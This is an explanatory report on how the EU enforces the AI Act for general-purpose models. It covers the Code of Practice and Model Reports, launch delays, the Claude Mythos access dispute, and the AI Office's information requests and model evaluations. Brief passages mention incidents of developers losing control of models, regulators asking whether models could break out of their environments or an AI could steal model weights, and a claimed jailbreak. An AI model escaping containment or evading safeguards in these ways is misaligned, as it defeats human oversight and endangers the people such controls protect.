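The company must update the Model Report if it has reason to believe that its justification for the release no longer holds. The reason could be a serious incident or a better test that shows the first assessment was wrong. If the company plans a significant change to the model, such as giving it access to a powerful new tool, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before offering the change to customers.

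The company can release the change before the AI Office has the updated report, because it has five business days to send the report after confirming it internally. It could confirm the update on a Monday, release the change on Tuesday and send the report the following Monday.

For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report "at least every six months". It can skip an update if the model has not changed or if the company will release a more capable one within a month. It must reassess the framework at least once a year. The company must give outside researchers free access to the released model for further testing, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one. It normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

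### What signing the Code changes

The deadlines for the framework and the Model Report come from the Code, not the Act. On 1 August 2025, the Commission published an opinion that the Code adequately covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board, which represents the member states, also considers it adequate. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

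Because the Code is voluntary, a signatory that sends its Model Report late has not automatically broken the law, but it has weakened its main evidence that it complies.

The European Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the Code. It may also count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. A company that has not signed must report to the AI Office the measures it relies on instead. The Commission suggests that the company compare these measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they manage risk.

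The law firm Paul Weiss summed up the position as "The Code is King". The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). An article in Tech Policy Press defended the arrangement, arguing that a company with its own way of complying would only have to demonstrate it to the regulator, and that this would begin as a dialogue before it became an investigation.

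Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists 26 companies among the first signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission's list does not include Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

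Elon Musk's company xAI announced at the end of July 2025 that it would sign only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). It therefore has to send frameworks and Model Reports like any other signatory, but must show some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said on 18 July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*) and that its measures went far beyond the AI Act. In the fuller statement that Mondaq reproduces, he shared the concern of more than 40 large European businesses that this over-reach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe".

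Kaplan did not say which measures went too far. The requirements for outside evaluators and a report at release are plausible candidates, since Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but mentions neither. The Commission would answer that the Act deliberately leaves such details to the Code.

People also disagree about how much the safety chapter adds to what companies were already doing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it goes far beyond current industry practice. But the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledged that the Code largely matches the industry's best practice, according to Tech Policy Press. Both can be right if best practice is not yet common.

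### Whether filing amounts to approval

Meta objected that the Code overreaches and creates legal uncertainty, but did not say that it requires companies to get permission before releasing a model. A stronger version of Meta's complaint would be that having to file a Model Report amounts in practice to needing approval.

A critic could argue that a sensible company will ask officials in advance whether they are satisfied that its model is safe enough, and wait for the answer before launching. The company has to justify the model's safety in writing by launch day. The officials can find that justification inadequate, and their authority can order the model off the market. The company also risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which Christoph puts at more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. On this argument, it would be rash to launch a major product over the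 officials' objections, especially as withdrawing a model that customers have built into their own products could cost far more than delaying it. Refusing to sign the Code would not help, because the company would only face more questions.

The critic could add that the AI Office encourages companies to behave this way. The Office expects early talks, and in the first year it offered to work closely with signatories so that their models could reach the EU market "without delay", in the European Commission's words. A company might worry that its launch would take longer without that cooperation.

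The argument works only if officials object before the launch, and the Code doesn't oblige them to respond. In the example, the company can release its model on 1 July after filing only an interim report. The model stays on sale even if nobody at the AI Office reads that report, whereas a new medicine can't be sold until regulators have reviewed and approved the application. The company also decides whether the risk is acceptable, though it has to write down its reasons. An official's doubts about a Model Report don't make the sale illegal, and the Commission has to establish an infringement before it can fine the company.

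The threat of fines and recalls also does not turn notification into approval, since many products that need no approval carry the same threat. A company can start selling a face cream without anyone's permission, even though it risks a fine and a recall if the cream proves unsafe.

Still, the critic is probably right about cases where officials know enough to raise a serious objection before launch and the company believes the Commission would act on it. A company with large sales in Europe would then probably wait or change the model. How often this happens depends largely on the AI Office's capacity to read what it receives. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules for models with systemic risk, but they still recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

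### Launches that companies delayed or withheld

If companies treated filing as a request for approval, some would be holding models back from the EU until the AI Office was satisfied. Companies have launched AI products late in Europe. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that the reasons they most often cite are data protection law, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant online platforms. Google, Apple and Meta have all said they delayed out of prudence, but CEPA, a think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspected them of trying to make a political point.

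The most systematic evidence on release delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a study by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. It examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and uses public sources to identify the most likely reason for each delay. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

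The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. (The 68 cases seem to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26.) The main obstacle was data protection law, particularly the rules on training with personal data. Nine cases had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release.

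Europeans sometimes had some access to a model even when its EU release was late. The web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, reached the EU 71 days after its American launch, but European developers could use the model through the API from the first day.

Surveys of small companies suggest a bigger problem. ACT, a trade association for small technology firms, reports that six in ten start-ups and small technology companies in the EU and UK face delayed access to frontier models. This can be consistent with the 11% figure, because a company that waited for a single model could answer yes. The result is also weak evidence about the AI Act's effects, because it combines the EU with the UK, where the Act does not apply in domestic law.

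Data protection law provides the best support for the critic's argument. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy. Bard launched in the EU a month later. In June 2024, Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant after the same regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. Neither company needed the regulator's formal approval, but both waited. The AI Office might be able to cause a similar delay with a well-timed objection to a Model Report.

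As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public record of a company delaying a launch for this reason. The study covers the first ten months in which signatories had to send Model Reports, when the Commission could not yet issue fines. The researchers warn that enforcement of the AI Act could create barriers in future (Figueiredo, 2026).

The researchers found no publicly released model that reached the EU late or not at all in the first five months of 2026. The gaps in European access were in models that companies offered only to selected organisations, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. US export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos, as well as Claude Fable, which had been widely available. The researchers concluded that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

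## Claude Mythos Preview, the model the EU could not obtain in spring 2026

In spring 2026, the European Commission wanted to examine Claude Mythos Preview, a new AI model with unusual hacking abilities, but it could not compel Anthropic, the American company that developed it, to provide it. Anthropic had announced the model in April and given it only to organisations it had selected. Most duties under the AI Act start when a company places a model on the EU market, and it was doubtful whether Anthropic had done so.

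### From the April announcement to access in September

Anthropic presented the model on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected partners use the model to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers exploit them. The core partners were 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Another 40 organisations, which Anthropic did not name, got access. All of them came from the United States, according to an AFP report relayed in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*.

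Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own access and published results within six days, as Farrell (2026) notes in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*. One of the institute's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and was the first model to finish all 32, while the next best model averaged 16, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. At that point the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

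EU countries had nothing comparable. POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The German agency had not been able to test the model.

Commission officials met Anthropic on 15 April and had held four or five meetings with the company by 11 May, receiving explanations but not the model itself (Schaefer, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, 2026). Economic commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said on 4 May that Anthropic had briefed the Commission on technical details of the model's cyber capabilities and risks (Reuters, *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says*, 2026). On 6 May, a European Parliament committee held a hearing on the subject, which Anthropic did not attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

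OpenAI then offered the Commission access to its own restricted cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer and said the talks with OpenAI and Anthropic were at different stages. Neither company was legally required to provide access, so it depended on what each was willing, or free, to share. Schaefer reports that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested another reason: Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, and the AI Office was still "an unknown quantity".

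Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask again (Bloomberg, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

The American government intervened before ENISA could start. In June, Anthropic gave its partners a newer model, Mythos 5, and released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Three days after the public release, Washington restricted both models because of a claimed jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), according to the think tank CEPS's paper *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The restrictions required Anthropic to block foreign nationals (White, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing,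 discuss digital sovereignty*), and Anthropic halted access to both models. The Commission responded that such controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

By 27 June, Anthropic had clearance to restore Mythos 5 only to certain US organisations (Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026)). On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that the invitation to ENISA "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and said it would intensify the talks (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). The US government had lifted its restrictions by mid-July.

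On 10 September, after the Commission's enforcement powers had taken effect, Regnier announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic's partners had already had the model for three months. The agency still had no access to a newer version, 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

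It is hard to credit the new powers with this result. Anthropic had made its offer two months before they took effect, and the American restrictions explain at least part of the delay. Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement", and there is no confirmed public record of a formal order to provide Mythos. Still, he had said in May that the Commission would use the powers to get access if needed, and Anthropic may have preferred to settle the matter first.

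The access also went to ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act. Using a model to look for weaknesses in European software is a different job from checking whether Anthropic has managed the model's risks. The enforcement powers were first tested in October, over incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

### Whether Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market

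A company can place a model on the EU market without a public release. Supplying a single business customer for use in the EU is enough, and the guidelines' examples include copying a model onto a customer's own computers, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). So whether Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market depended on where its roughly 50 chosen partners used it, not on how few there were.

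Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the Commission's final guidelines tied all their examples of placing a model on the market to the EU market, which the draft had left vague. On that reading, supplying a model to an American company for use in the United States does not place it on the EU market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, took this view of Mythos in April, telling POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the market.

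There are several arguments on the other side, and most of them depend on facts that Anthropic and its partners have not made public.

The simplest possibility is that a partner used the model in Europe. Many Project Glasswing companies have large European offices. If one of them let engineers in Dublin send requests to Mythos Preview, Anthropic would arguably have supplied the model for use in the EU, even though its customer was American.

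A partner could also have built the model into a product. For example, an American security company could have put Mythos Preview in a vulnerability scanner and sold the scanner in Germany. According to Freshfields, Anthropic would then normally count as the provider of the model, unless it had clearly excluded such use. Anthropic could do so with a clause in its contracts. Using Mythos to repair a web browser would not count as building it into a product, because the repaired browser contains no part of the model.

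Anthropic's own use of the model might also have counted as placing it on the EU market. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that this can include a system that only the company's staff use, because the Act counts supplying a system for one's own use in the EU as putting it into service. If Anthropic had given its European staff a coding assistant that ran on Mythos Preview, that could have been enough.

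Pistillo also sets out the objections. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Reading "placing on the market" broadly enough to cover a company's own use would also leave hardly any difference between that phrase and "putting into service", which the Act treats as separate. Pistillo considers the question open, but finds the argument from recital 97 more persuasive than a broad reading of "placing on the market".

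CMS raises the case of a model that its developer blocks in the EU but that someone elsewhere uses to break into computers in the EU. The Act covers some providers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". If Mythos wrote a program to attack a hospital in Lyon, that program could be seen as output used in the EU. CMS considers it unclear whether this would bring the model under the Act.

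The argument looks weak for Chapter V. The provision on output applies to AI systems, while the duties in Articles 53 and 55 fall on companies that place models on the market. Recital 22 refers to output intended for use in the EU, and Anthropic did not intend its model's output to be used to attack a hospital. A model's capacity to cause harm in Europe helps determine whether it has systemic risk, but does not by itself mean that the model has been placed on the EU market.

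If necessary, CMS adds, Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model is on the market.

On the public facts, the April release probably did not place the model on the EU market. The case that it had been placed there became stronger over the summer. By 14 July, Project Glasswing had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to White. A single commercial user in an EU country would have been enough to count as placing it on the market. It is less clear whether ENISA's access counts, since Anthropic could say that letting a public agency test a model is not a commercial supply.

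The public release of Fable 5, which CEPS describes as a version of Mythos with guardrails, may matter more. If the two shared a pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model. If Europeans could also use Fable 5, the Commission could argue that Anthropic had placed that model on the market, including the version it kept for its partners. The Commission could not have made this argument about Mythos Preview in April, when there was no public version.

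### What the Commission could do in April

Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, and Regnier said in April that the Code obliged the company to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (PYMNTS). The Code's wording gives him some support, because a signatory must find a model's risks acceptable before it continues developing or using the model, not only before selling it.

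This gave officials good reason to ask Anthropic how it was managing the risks, but they could not require it to answer or to let them test the model. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the hearing on 6 May that the Commission would have these powers from 2 August (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). Until then, Anthropic could refuse a request without risking a fine.

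The AI Office's new powers in August might not have secured access to Mythos, because they serve to enforce the duties of providers. If Anthropic had kept the model out of Europe, it could have argued that it was not the model's provider under the Act and disputed a formal demand for access. Sioli said that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in order to operate in the EU (LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

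The one formal step already open to the Commission was to designate Mythos Preview as a model with systemic risk. CMS thought the Commission could do so even without having evaluated the model, but called this "unlikely to be a productive move". Designation would have added little, since CMS saw no realistic doubt that Mythos had systemic risk, and the Act already presumed this if the model was above the compute threshold. Nor would it have given officials access. But it would have forced the Commission to take a position on whether the Act covered a withheld model, during talks in which it was asking Anthropic for a favour.

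Anthropic would also have been hard to fault for the release measures that kept European officials from seeing the model. Kuśmierz points out in *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* that EU guidance on systemic risk suggests such measures, including releasing a model in stages and only to vetted users.

### The case for approval before release

Farrell, who works on EU policy at the think tank Pour Demain, concludes from the episode that a future revision of the AI Act should require authorisation before a company can market a general-purpose model with systemic risk. EU law does not usually leave such decisions to private companies for medicines, aircraft, chemicals or medical devices. The AI Act requires an assessment before sale for AI used in hiring, but not for a model that can break into a company's network.

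Anthropic's caution was voluntary, and Farrell worries most about a competitor that does not share it. About a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI presented GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model of similar ability that it planned to release far less restrictively. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, told POLITICO he found it deeply concerning that technology companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle these risks.

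If Anthropic had needed a licence for its model, it would also have had to persuade officials to grant one, and it could hardly have expected to get it without letting them test the model. With no such requirement in spring 2026, officials had to persuade Anthropic to share the model.

The comparison with other products fits medicines and aircraft better than chemicals. The EU requires authorisation for medicines and certification for aircraft, but most chemicals need only registration, and authorisation is reserved for listed substances of very high concern. Unlike a medicine, a general-purpose model is also not a finished product. Kuśmierz compares it to a jet engine that manufacturers can put into many different machines, but this arguably helps Farrell's case, because EU aviation law requires certification of the engine as well as the aircraft.

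According to *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski, 2026), the Act is built on European product safety law, but its provisions on general-purpose models, which legislators drafted later, depart from that framework. Farrell's proposal would bring the rules for those models closer to the rest of the Act. It would be difficult to apply because AI regulators lack the agreed tests and decades of accident reports that aviation authorities work from. The UK institute's results show that officials can measure some dangerous abilities quickly, but there is no accepted score at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell.

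### What approval would not have changed

An approval rule would not have helped with Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic was not trying to sell the model to Europeans, so it would have had no reason to apply for approval. American companies could have kept using the model, and anyone who stole or copied it could still have used it to attack European networks. The rule might even have made matters worse by giving Anthropic another reason to keep the model out of Europe.

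A supporter of approval could reply that few companies will give up a market as large as the EU for long. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only two months after announcing Mythos Preview, and an approval rule would have required it to get consent before offering Fable 5 in the EU. This is a good answer for models that companies intend to sell widely, but it does not cover models that they keep for themselves or for a few American partners, which may be the most capable ones.

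Many of the European complaints that spring were about lacking access to Mythos. Banks wanted to test their defences with it, and members of the European Parliament demanded access on equal terms with the Americans. A power to refuse a model would have been of little use to them. They needed a right to early access, and even that would have conflicted with the American restrictions in June. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the Parliament, had already objected in May to the idea of Washington deciding "which AI models we are allowed to see".

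CEPS makes a different objection, about models that anyone can download. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025, Italy banned its app within 72 hours, but the model's parameters remained freely available. Refusing to approve a model would have the same weakness, because copies spread across websites in many countries. CEPS argues that the EU already has most of the legal text it needs. It recommends giving the AI Office the ability to test models' hacking skills itself and putting duties on platforms where people download models, such as Hugging Face.

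Under an approval regime, the AI Office would also need many more people. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. A company and its European customers would have to wait for these officials to approve a model before its release.

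The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview without having the legal power to demand access. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and had already tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch, according to The Decoder. Farrell wants the EU to copy the institute's higher salaries and faster recruitment, but also to strengthen the law, because the British arrangement depends entirely on the companies' goodwill.

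## The first requests for information, August 2026

In the spring, Anthropic could decline to answer the Commission's questions about Mythos Preview without risking a fine. That changed on 2 August. According to Mätzler, the AI Office used its new power on 24 August, when it sent its first formal requests for information.

### How a request works

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it sends a formal request. The Act doesn't require this dialogue and sets no agenda or time limit for it.

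According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may then ask for any documentation the provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, such as its training and test results. It may also ask for additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, so officials can ask about things the provider has never written down, such as how many of its engineers can copy a model's parameters.

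The request must include:

- its legal basis and purpose;
- the information the Commission wants;
- the deadline for answering;
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The Commission does not need to suspect the company of anything, but the duty to state a purpose could still limit what it asks. Orrick (2024) draws lessons from competition law about the Commission's investigative powers under the AI Act. In competition cases decided in 2016, the Court of Justice annulled information demands to several cement makers because the Commission had explained its reasons too vaguely. A provider that receives a very long questionnaire with a one-line purpose might try the same argument.

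The provider or its EU representative must supply the information. The provider's lawyers may respond on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible if their answer is wrong.

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply with a request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for breaches of the safety duties. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest mistake by a careful company should not lead to a fine. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response.

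The Scientific Panel can also ask the AI Office to request information, though the Office may refuse. At least a third of the panel's members must agree, and the panel must show that the information is necessary and proportionate for its work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

### Whether a company can ignore a "simple request"

Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the Commission can ask a company for information by simple request or by decision. Only a decision obliges the company to answer, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply to a simple request.

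Article 91 of the AI Act provides for one kind of request, whereas the Digital Services Act separates simple requests from requests by decision. The required contents closely follow the Digital Services Act's list for simple requests. As under that list, a request must warn of fines for incorrect answers but need not mention fines for failing to reply. Yet Article 91 also requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not.

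| | Simple request under the Digital Services Act | Decision under the Digital Services Act | Request under Article 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the Commission fine it for a misleading answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the Commission fine it for not answering? | No | Yes | Yes, on the wording of Article 101 |
| Can the Commission impose daily penalties until it answers? | No | Yes | The Act contains no clear power to do so |
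| Can the company challenge it directly in court? | Generally not | Yes | Unsettled |

A "simple request" under the AI Act is legally much closer to a binding decision than its name suggests, but the Commission may treat it more gently in practice. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send another request if a company does not answer, and the company risks a fine if it still fails to reply. This resembles the Digital Services Act's sequence of a simple request followed by a decision.

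A second request would also make a fine easier to defend. A company fined for ignoring the first letter could complain that the Commission had warned it only about wrong answers. The Commission could reply that the Act itself requires an answer, but its case would be stronger if it had given the company another chance.

### Who received the August requests

The Commission has not named the recipients or published their exact number. On 26 August, a spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). On 1 September, the Commission gave the same figure and said the requests mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Virkkunen later confirmed that Chinese companies were among the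 recipients.

Press reports disagree about which companies had to answer which questions. According to a Reuters report published by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about safety and security, and only later about transparency and copyright. Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen in the week of the requests, reported that more than 30 companies received copyright questions and that only some developers of the most advanced models received safety questions.

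Euractiv's version is more likely to be right because it fits both the Act and Mätzler's account of additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. A company without such a model has no Article 55 duties for officials to check, and the safety chapter's lead drafters expected far fewer than 30 companies to have those duties.

Some of the most advanced developers received no safety questions. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them over the previous months. Officials may therefore have sent a company safety questions only because they knew less about it than about its competitors, so a request does not imply that they suspected it of breaking the law.

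Hacking incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models over the summer had drawn attention to the new powers. But when the Commission announced the requests, it would not say whether either company had received one, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*.

### What the Commission asked

The Commission has not published the questionnaires, but Virkkunen described the safety questions in her interview with Euractiv and in two speeches in October. They covered:

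- security, including how companies protect their computers and buildings and how they would prevent people or an AI from stealing a model;
- external evaluation, including how much access outside evaluators get and how companies respond to safety recommendations from outside;
- monitoring, meaning how companies watch what people do with a model after its release.

On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the security questions also covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The panel held a special meeting that day on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen named the same three topics of security, external evaluation and monitoring.

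Article 55 expressly requires adequate cybersecurity, so the Commission has a clear basis for asking about theft. Its basis for asking about outside evaluators and monitoring is less direct, because those measures appear only in the Code of Practice, which Meta, for example, has not signed.

Meta would still find it hard to refuse to answer such questions if it had a model with systemic risk on the EU market. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods and to mitigate risks from the models' use. Officials cannot judge whether a company has done either without knowing who tested the model and how the company detects misuse. If Meta answered that it used no outside evaluators, the Commission would have to show that Meta's own testing fell short of the Act's standard to prove an infringement.

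The copyright questions concerned duties that apply to every provider. Euractiv had found that many developers published only a brief summary of their training data, or none. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to companies that had not published the summary on the official form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. If that was true of all of the more than 30 recipients, much of the industry had failed to do at least one of these things a year after the duties began.

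### What officials could learn before August

Before August, the AI Office relied on what signatories of the Code sent it and on its technical compliance dialogues, an approach Mätzler describes as "very cooperative". The Office could do little about a company that gave incomplete or misleading information.

A formal request gives a company a deadline and puts it at risk of a fine for a misleading answer. This mattered because some companies had ignored informal questions about copyright. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the AI Office also later sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had voluntarily provided on the summer's incidents insufficient.

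Formal requests can make companies less candid, though. Because an incomplete answer can cost 3% of turnover, a company will have its lawyers check every sentence. An engineer in an informal meeting might admit that a test worked badly, whereas a written reply would probably describe the test accurately but in the most favourable terms the lawyers could find. The AI Office therefore has good reason to keep up the dialogues, which the European Commission said it would "if anything, intensify" after August.

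The Commission also has to check companies' replies against other evidence, because the rules for general-purpose models do not let it search a provider's offices as it can in a competition case. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models. An employee could use the whistleblower tool to report, for example, that a security measure the company described in its reply was never switched on.

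### Burden and trade secrets

Mätzler writes that the requests were harder to answer than their title implied. A large developer that has signed the Code can draw on its Model Reports, but a small one may have to write much of the material from scratch. A company with several models also has to work out which of them the questions cover, because older models have a grace period.

Companies worry about secrecy as well as workload. According to Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*, developers have become more reluctant to reveal what data they train on as competition has intensified, while copyright owners press for more openness. A full answer about training data would interest a competitor trying to copy the model and an author preparing a lawsuit. An answer about security could be even more sensitive, since a thief might learn from it which defences to expect.

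Article 91 has no exception for trade secrets, so a provider cannot refuse a request merely because the answer is commercially valuable. But under Article 78, officials may request only data that is strictly necessary. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, keep trade secrets and source code confidential, and delete the data once they no longer need it.

Further protections apply to the way officials handle the documents:

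- the EU SEND platform protects the confidentiality and integrity of what providers submit, according to the European Commission;
- members of the Scientific Panel have signed declarations of confidentiality;
- an implementing regulation in force since 10 August covers confidential information in proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

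Journalists and competitors can ask for Commission documents under the EU's general law on public access. The Commission can refuse if releasing them would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

These rules should prevent officials from publishing a company's secrets or passing them to a competitor, but they cannot rule out theft. If the AI Office collects descriptions of the defences at several leading laboratories, its computers become a more attractive target. It could reduce that risk by asking to inspect the most sensitive documents without keeping copies, although a company would have to trust that officials had understood what they saw.

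A provider might also fear that its answers will be used against it. In the 1989 Orkem case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could make a company supply facts and documents in a competition investigation, but not admit an infringement. If the courts apply the same principle to the AI Act, the Commission could ask a provider to say who had access to a model's parameters, but not whether its security was inadequate under Article 55.

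### Documents on demand and the right to sell

Notification regimes also commonly let regulators demand documents from a company that has caused no known harm, so this power is not necessarily a step towards approval. The company responsible for a face cream, for example, must keep a file with the product's safety assessment and show it to the national authority on request.

A request under Article 91 also does not stop the company from releasing its model. Suppose that the company with the 400-billion-parameter model already has an older model on the EU market. On 1 June 2027, a month before the planned release, the AI Office asks how the company would prevent theft of the new model's parameters and sets a deadline of 28 June. If the company misses the deadline, it may still release the model on 1 July, but it risks a fine for not answering. If it answers and its security turns out to be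 poor, the Commission needs a separate legal measure to keep the model off the market.

The company might dispute the request if the new model were its first, because it would not yet have placed any model on the market. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, but a court might have to decide how much this allows officials to ask a company before its first release.

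The provider has to produce the evidence, which helps officials who could not otherwise find out what happens inside the company. But the Commission still bears most of the burden of proving an infringement.

The Digital Services Act suggests how long it can take to get from a first request to a fine. The Commission sent the social network X its first formal request in October 2023, opened proceedings that December and imposed its first fine two years later. AI companies replace their leading models several times in such a period. On 9 October 2026, Virkkunen was still assessing the answers to the August requests, and as of early December there is no confirmed public record of a fine for a late or misleading reply.

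## How the Commission can test a model itself

A company's answers to a request for information may be incomplete or wrong, and officials cannot search its offices to check, but they can test the model. *Article 92* of the AI Act sets the conditions for doing so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, adds rules on access to the model and on outside experts.

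### Two grounds for an evaluation

The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it has gathered through formal requests is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without having to ask for documents first.

If officials doubt that a small company's documentation accurately describes how it trained a model without systemic risk, they have to send a request for information before they can test the model. They can skip this step if they suspect that one of the most advanced models can help people make a biological weapon.

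The AI Office can order a compliance check under Article 92 only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, and documents that a company volunteers don't count as information gathered under Article 91. Constantin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, which the AI Office found insufficient, so it sent formal requests. It could not have ordered a compliance check until the replies to those requests also proved insufficient.

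On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent. Article 92 sets no procedure or deadline for the consultation. The Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), so in an urgent case the Office would probably have to consult it in writing.

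Before the Commission requests access to the model, the Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the company about its tests and safeguards. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. The Commission can do all this without opening formal proceedings against the company.

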